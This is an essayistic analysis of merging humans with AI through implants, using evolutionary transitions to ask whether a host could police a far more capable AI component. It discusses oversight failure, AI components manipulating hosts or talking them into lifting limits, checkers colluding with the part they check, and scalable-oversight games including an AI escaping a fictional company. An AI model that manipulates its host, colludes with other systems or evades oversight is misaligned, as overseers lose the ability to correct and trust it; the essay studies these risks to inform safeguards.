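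The experimenters also let only balanced communities survive. A society that favoured the hybrids with the highest incomes or the most children would have no particular reason to protect the human's share of control. A capable AI component might also influence the people deciding which hybrids to favour, whereas neither strain could influence the experimenters.

Rainey predicts that continued selection would lead the strains to evolve ways to maintain the mixture without help, for example by sticking together. The experiment did not test this prediction. It shows only that strict outside rules can preserve a partnership between near-identical bacteria.

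### Whether an imposed partnership lasts

Rainey and others call an outside structure of this kind a scaffold. In Rainey's example, microbes in a pond can reach the oxygen at the surface only by growing around reeds. Each reed supports a separate mat of cells. When one mat collapses, cells from another can colonise its reed, so the mats reproduce even though the cells have not evolved to make them do so. A law requiring families to copy their AI would also be a scaffold.

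If people later repealed the law, the partnership would last only if it no longer needed that scaffold. Rainey is optimistic, citing a 2020 model in which two kinds of cell evolved interactions that kept their communities stable across generations after the scaffold was gone. But Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues found that many imposed traits would not last (*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, 2024).

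In the model, particles live in patches with limited resources, and each can copy itself or leave to start a new group elsewhere. In the simplest version, each particle has a fixed chance of copying itself, and the best value depends on patch size. When patches returned to their original size, the chance of copying evolved back.

In another version, Doulcier and colleagues let particles respond to one another and gave each a coordination score from 0 to 1. At 0.5, a particle ignores the others. At 1, it always copies itself when alone and always leaves when it has company, which produces the most new groups. In patches with 100 units of resources, particles that started at 0.5 evolved to about 0.41. A score of 1 would also have been stable, but to reach it the particles would have had to pass through scores at which they did worse, the worst being about 0.66.

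In patches with 20 units, that obstacle disappeared and the score rose towards 1. The particles stayed coordinated after returning to large patches only if the small patches had lasted long enough.

An imposed trait therefore lasts only if it is stable without the scaffold, the scaffold removes the obstacle that kept the trait from evolving before, and the scaffold stays in place until the population has passed that obstacle. A law on inherited AI might fail any one of these conditions. For example, if families did better by switching to a company's newest model once the law ended, the arrangement would collapse however long the law had been in force.

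The model also makes lasting cooperation easier than it might be in practice. Migrating particles can settle only in empty patches, and Doulcier and colleagues suggest that mixing between occupied patches could make it harder for a scaffold to have a lasting effect. Software, by contrast, can spread between households in seconds. The model also has only one kind of particle, so it does not cover partners with unequal abilities. The scaffold's effect tends to disappear when groups become large.

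### Who ends up in command

Even a successful merger could leave humans in the weaker position. Rainey points out that the eukaryotic cell's two partners did not share control equally. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. He argues that under selection on a human-AI pair, having created the AI likewise "would confer no protection" on humans. The partner best placed to coordinate information and reproduction could take control, and humans could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

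An implanted AI would be the partner inside, like the mitochondrion, but that would not guarantee its subordination. The enclosed partner did lose most of its genes in the merger that produced mitochondria, and again in the one that produced chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plant cells. A parasitic barnacle, however, lives inside a crab and takes over its body.

What a partner gives up may matter more than where it is. The bacterium's genes moved into the host's chromosomes, and the bacterium lost its own copies. If a human host let her AI component manage her appointments, money and medical decisions, she might lose the skills and records she needed to take them back. She would give up functions rather than genes, but control would again move in one direction.

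Rainey describes a version of this that requires no implant. A company could encode its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, then copy the system to start new companies with new recruits. Competition would favour the combinations that made the most successful copies of themselves. He expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

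A subordinate part is safe only while the whole needs it. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut, had lost its mitochondria. It could get energy without them, and it had acquired bacterial genes that did another essential job mitochondria normally do. Humans who supplied energy or labour to an AI-run hybrid could likewise become dispensable if machines learned to supply both.

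### What the merger does to the argument about hybrids

The eukaryotic cell weakens the claim that organisms need relatedness to police their parts. Its founders were about as distantly related as two living things can be, yet they became one individual. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader challenge to the usual emphasis on relatedness. On this view, cooperation need not come first, because selection on a group can produce it once the group reproduces as a unit. High relatedness among a cell's mitochondria still limits conflict between them, but it did not unite the original partners.

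The eukaryotic cell supports the case for hybrids less than it might seem to. Joint inheritance and a very long time kept its unrelated partners cooperating, as relatedness does for the cells of a body, and an implant from a company has neither. Anyone who drops relatedness from the first premise because of the eukaryotic cell has to rely more on shared reproductive fate.

The merger also supports the revised claim about power, that the parts acting against a violator must together be stronger than it is. The cell became stable through an unequal partnership, in which one partner lost nearly all its genes and came to depend on the other for the proteins that copy the few it has left. A mitochondrion can still harm the cell, but the nucleus has thousands of genes in which a suppressor could arise. For a hybrid to become stable in the same way, one side would have to lose most of its power,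 and a large capability gap makes that side more likely to be the human.

A stable hybrid might not serve its human part. Rainey writes that selection on a combined individual would favour traits that benefit the whole "irrespective of negative consequences for the lower-level units". If the AI were inherited, a pair's success would be measured by how many descendants it left. An AI that persuaded its host to abandon a career she loved and have six children could spread, even if she was miserable. By the standard of the whole, the AI might not count as rogue, because it would be doing what selection on the pair rewarded.

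Mitochondria have been extraordinarily successful in terms of numbers, since nearly every complex cell contains them. A bacterium loses nothing it could care about when its genes move to a nucleus, but a person can care about losing control of her life, and having many descendants would not make up for that loss.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as saying that a transition of this kind would be neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions often reduced autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. This fairly describes the wholes that survived, but it does not address whether their parts would have chosen to join. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that he and Rainey also want people to steer the process so that humans keep their agency.

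Few replies have been published so far. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) accepts Rainey and Hochberg's question but separates it from whether a human and an AI system would think as one, because a pair could reproduce as a unit without sharing a mind, or share more of their thinking while still reproducing separately. For full cognitive integration, Shi requires the two to maintain and revise shared representations of events, guided by the human's goals and open to the human's correction. No existing system has been shown to do this. Depending on an AI would not be enough, since a navigation app can become indispensable without becoming part of its user's mind.

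Shi also says that dependence does not show whether a new centre of control has emerged, and recommends designs that let users inspect, reject or delete what an AI contributes. Designers would have to build in those powers, because the evolution of a combined individual would not guarantee them. Rainey's institute announced that a workshop in Plön, Germany, would discuss human-AI individuality in November 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

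## Whether the substitutes hold when the AI far outstrips its host

A host can police her AI component only if she and whatever acts on her side are together stronger than it in the abilities that matter for policing. She is far ahead of today's speech decoders. As AI improves, engineers could try to keep her side stronger by speeding up the host, limiting the AI, splitting it into parts that check one another, or adding a second AI to guard her. Any of these might work while the capability gap is small, but according to the third premise of the argument about hybrids, none of them is enough when the gap is large.

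### Speeding up the host

Musk's case for merging is largely about speed. He has said that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow a way to communicate with computers. According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), he predicted on October 30, 2026 that Neuralink's first product would, within a few years, let people send information far faster than anyone can speak or type. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* describes this as a long-term ambition.

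An implant can reach such speeds only if the person has something to send that quickly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. One of their examples is an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

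2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Fingers do not seem to be the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube, which has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, for about 5.5 seconds, taking in information at 11.8 bits per second. Zheng's estimate for champion video gamers was also 10 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) reports that she had expected them to be faster, but gamers choose between fewer keys than typists do.

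Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion". A person has one thought at a time, but because she could have any of about a thousand in the next second, she feels as if she could have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already carry.

The figure is only a rough guide. Their table ranges from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) obtained 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental processes that select and prioritise information.

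Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, as reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to unconscious control of movement. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings is still possible. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) gives the example of a mugging victim who can picture the attacker's face clearly but needs a long time to describe it to a sketch artist.

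These are good reasons to expect faster control of a robotic arm, and perhaps some way of sharing a mental image. But the limit seems to hold for deliberate work, such as checking an AI component. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

Implants for moving a cursor have already reached about 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one Neuralink participant passed that rate in his first week. Speech is slower. In preliminary results Neuralink published in October 2026, a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors, which is about 6 bits per second by the typist formula. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) gives averages of 62 and 78 words a minute for two other systems.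 A comfortable speed for a spoken presentation is about 160 words a minute, so for now anyone who can talk would communicate more slowly through an implant.

The hardware can carry more than this. Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests of its own device, but that is the capacity of the interface. Jiang distinguishes this capacity from the neural states that software can identify, and both from what a person can select and confirm. A person may have a word active in her brain while she is still choosing between several, or prepare a movement and then cancel it. An interface that acted before she chose would have to rely on the AI's guesses about her choices, so the extra speed would come from the AI component.

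Even a perfect interface would do little to improve the host's judgement. If she needs nine seconds to work out whether one of the component's decisions is in her interests, and one second to signal her answer, she can check 360 decisions an hour. An implant that made signalling instantaneous would raise that only to 400. The command to stop the component takes only one bit, which a button could send, and the hard part is knowing when to send it. An implant might one day improve her reasoning too, but if the improvement came from the AI component, she would be relying on the component to check itself.

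A faster link could also favour the AI. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and AI agents, puts the most a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits per second. Communication from the agent to the person has much more room to improve, because the agent can present information as a diagram instead of prose. The paper does not cover neural interfaces, but if the same imbalance held for them, a faster two-way link would increase the AI's influence on its host more than her control over it.

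### Capping the AI component

If the host can't speed up, engineers could slow the AI down. Zheng and Meister mention that when AI systems play against people in tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, they may act only at a rate humans can sustain. But a speed limit does not limit the quality of the AI's decisions. A chess grandmaster limited to one move a day would still beat a beginner. To keep the host ahead, engineers would have to restrict what the AI can work out or do, for instance by using a smaller model or denying it access to the host's bank account.

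A cap is more secure if the AI component never had the ability to exceed it. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because they lose a little DNA from the ends of their chromosomes at each division. But every cell has the gene for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds those ends, and most cancers switch it on. Similarly, a powerful model under restrictions could regain its full ability if someone lifted the restrictions or the model found a way around them. A small model has no hidden ability to regain, although it could still call on a larger one over the internet.

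A reliable cap on the AI's capability would satisfy the condition on power by keeping the host stronger than the component. But it would do so by preventing a large capability gap, so it doesn't show that anyone could police an AI far more capable than its host. A cap also gives up much of the purpose of merging. Altman and Musk want people to keep pace with advanced AI, and a host whose component stayed near human level would soon fall behind uncapped systems.

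Competition would make the cap hard to keep. Suppose a host who removes it gains £5,000 a year at the expense of hosts who keep theirs, while the uncapped AI does her an average of £2,000 of harm. If everyone removes the cap, the gains cancel out and each host is left with the harm.

| | Others keep the cap | Others remove the cap |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the cap | £0 | −£5,000 |
| She removes the cap | +£3,000 | −£2,000 |

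She is £3,000 better off without the cap, whatever the other hosts do. But if every host drops it, each ends up £2,000 worse off than if they had all kept it.

Hosts therefore have little reason to maintain their own caps, and a maker that insisted on them would lose customers to one that didn't. A government could bind every maker in its territory, but it would face the same problem with other governments. Governments would need to agree on a common limit and be able to check that everyone observed it.

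Merging does nothing to solve this problem and may make it worse. A limit on an AI system in a data centre restricts a company's product, while a limit on an AI component also restricts what its host can do. A host who regarded the AI as part of herself might resent the limit as a restriction on her own mind.

### Splitting the AI into parts that check one another

A body's healthy cells outnumber a rogue cell, and a hybrid could imitate this by having many AI parts instead of one. If one part proposed a payment, for example, several others would examine it before the money left the host's account. Each checker could be as capable as the part it checked, so the gap between the AI and the human would matter less.

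This works only if the checkers fail independently. Suppose each checker misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, three checkers will all miss the same action only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). But if half of each checker's failures come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 50 harmful actions in 1,000. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that number.

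Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on one set of benchmark results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The figure was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, which suggests that progress in AI will not automatically produce more independent checkers.

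The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote failed even though some model had the correct answer.

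Models from different companies can also get the same questions wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, including six that all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory.

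Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead otherwise dissimilar models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models make the same mistake on the same question. It links shared failures to how much models differ in the way they generate answers. Engineers might therefore make a panel of checkers somewhat more independent by combining very different models. But exam questions are only a rough guide to which harmful actions the panel would overlook.

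Engineers could also let any single checker block an action, so that one model could stop it if the others missed the problem. But false alarms would add up. If each of 15 checkers independently objected to 2 per cent of harmless actions, together they would block about 26 per cent of them. A host who had to settle that many disputes might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Checkers could also cooperate with the part they are supposed to check. METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents meant to work in isolation had acted together.

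Building the panel from copies of one model would make the AI parts related to one another but not to the host. The copies wouldn't necessarily favour one another, because identical systems can still have conflicting aims, but they would tend to have the same faults. Unlike a new cancer mutation, which is in only one cell, a fault in the model's weights is in every copy. If the model were biased towards one company's products, for example, none of the copies would be likely to report the bias as a problem.

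A panel of models from rival companies would be less uniform, but the host would still be one part among many. Under the majority definition in Scott and West's model, the hybrid's interests could then be the panel's. A panel protects the host only if enough of its members act in her interests, and adding members does not ensure that.

### Adding a trusted guardian

The host could instead have a single AI guardian, as capable as the AI component, to protect her from the component. But she would need some reason to trust the guardian, and if it is far more capable than she is, she can't check it any better than she can check the component. Each additional guardian, added to watch the one before, would raise the same problem. If she chooses a guardian weak enough for her to check, it will be far less capable than the component.

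One proposal, called nested scalable oversight, is to build a chain in which each overseer is only slightly less capable than the system it oversees. A person would check a modest AI system, which would check a better one, and so on until the last was capable enough to oversee the component. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely this is to work by having language models play games in which one side tries to defeat the other's supervision.

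They measured general ability in Elo points, a rating scale from chess, using ratings from a website where people compare the answers of two AI systems. A lead of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger system's answer about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds across a gap of that size, using the best number of steps for each game.

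| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would succeed half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing. The chances of success generally fall further as the gap in ability widens. A chain also fails if any link fails. If five links each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

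Engels and colleagues obtained these estimates by extrapolating trends from simplified games, in which they prompted the models to deceive. A system with its own goals may behave differently. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any real hybrid, but they are evidence that a chain of overseers does not make a large gap in ability harmless. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

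A host would need oversight to succeed again and again. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If each new system has a chance p of escaping control permanently, and a new one arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With p at 5 per cent and a new version of the AI component every four months, a host would have about a 46 per cent chance of still being in control after five years.

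A guardian can be much less capable than the AI component if its job is simple. A bank's limit on daily withdrawals restricts a clever thief as much as a foolish one. A small program that engineers could verify completely might likewise block any payment above £500, or hold a message until the host had confirmed it. But such rules work only against harms that someone can define in advance. A rule that stopped the component from gradually shifting its host's opinions would be much harder to write, and the component might persuade her to raise the payment limit.

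If engineers learned to build a highly capable guardian that deserved the host's trust, they could probably use the same methods to build the AI component, and the host would then need a guardian much less.

### Installing safeguards before the gap opens

All these measures look weak against an AI that is already far ahead, but engineers could install them while the host is still stronger. Theoretical work by El Mouden and colleagues gives this idea some support, since it found that policing persists more easily than it starts. An early safeguard could also protect later ones, for example by requiring the host's consent before anyone removes a limit.

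However, a safeguard designed for a weak AI has to keep working against stronger ones. If a safeguard held until the AI component could complete tasks ten times as long as it could at installation, it would last about 10 to 14 months at the recent rates of doubling on METR's measures. One that held up to a hundredfold increase would last only twice as long. Task length is an imperfect measure of the ability to evade control. A switch that physically cuts the power would not fail in this way, but it protects the host only while she is willing to use it.

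Engineers can install spending limits, activity logs and an off switch without merging anyone with an AI. An implant allows some safeguards of its own, such as hardware that can read signals from the brain but can't send any back, but these reduce a danger that the implant itself creates. Merging also makes early mistakes harder to correct, since replacing faulty hardware requires surgery.

### Building an AI that needs no policing

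If the AI component fully shared its host's goals, its greater ability would be good for her. Alignment in this sense would be the most complete answer to the fear that the AI would pursue its own ends.

Engineers would have to produce such an AI and also know that they had succeeded. If the system is more capable than the people and programs testing it, a weaker overseer is again judging a stronger system. The AI would also have to stay aligned through retraining, attacks by hackers and new instructions from its maker.

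An implant might give the AI a detailed record of what its host wants, but a badly aligned AI could use that record to manipulate her. An AI that reliably cared about her interests could look after them from a data centre, without merging with her.

### Enforcement from outside

Developers, auditors and governments could supply the strength that a host lacks. They have far more people and money than she does, and they can use other AI systems. They are the closest equivalent to the majority that acts against a rogue gene or cell. A large gap in ability between the host and her AI component would matter much less if she had allies who could inspect the component and shut it down.

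Those allies would have to notice the harm, be strong enough to stop it and want to help her. A developer might profit from the behaviour she wanted stopped. An auditor who used AI to inspect AI would again face correlated errors and weak oversight, though with more time and better equipment than a host has. A government might act quickly if hybrids threatened public safety but take little interest in whether a host was slowly giving up the life she wanted.

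Merging would make the outsiders' work harder. An auditor can examine an ordinary AI system's records without seeing anyone's unspoken thoughts. But as Jiang explains, software can detect neural states that a person has not chosen to express, so an implant's records might contain words that the host had considered and rejected. An auditor might need to see those records to find out what the component had done with them, but the host would have good reason to keep them private.

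Jiang also notes that law and ordinary social life depend on being able to say what someone intended and agreed to. If an AI component acted on a half-formed intention, both the host and an investigator might be unable to tell whose decision it was. Requiring the host to confirm each action would leave a clearer record but lose some of the speed that Musk hopes to gain.

Shutting down a dangerous component would also harm its host. A regulator that found a serious fault in an ordinary AI service could order the company to withdraw it that day, and most customers could switch to another. If 10,000 people relied on an implanted system to speak or move, the same order would take away those abilities. The regulator might have to leave the faulty system running until a safe replacement was ready.
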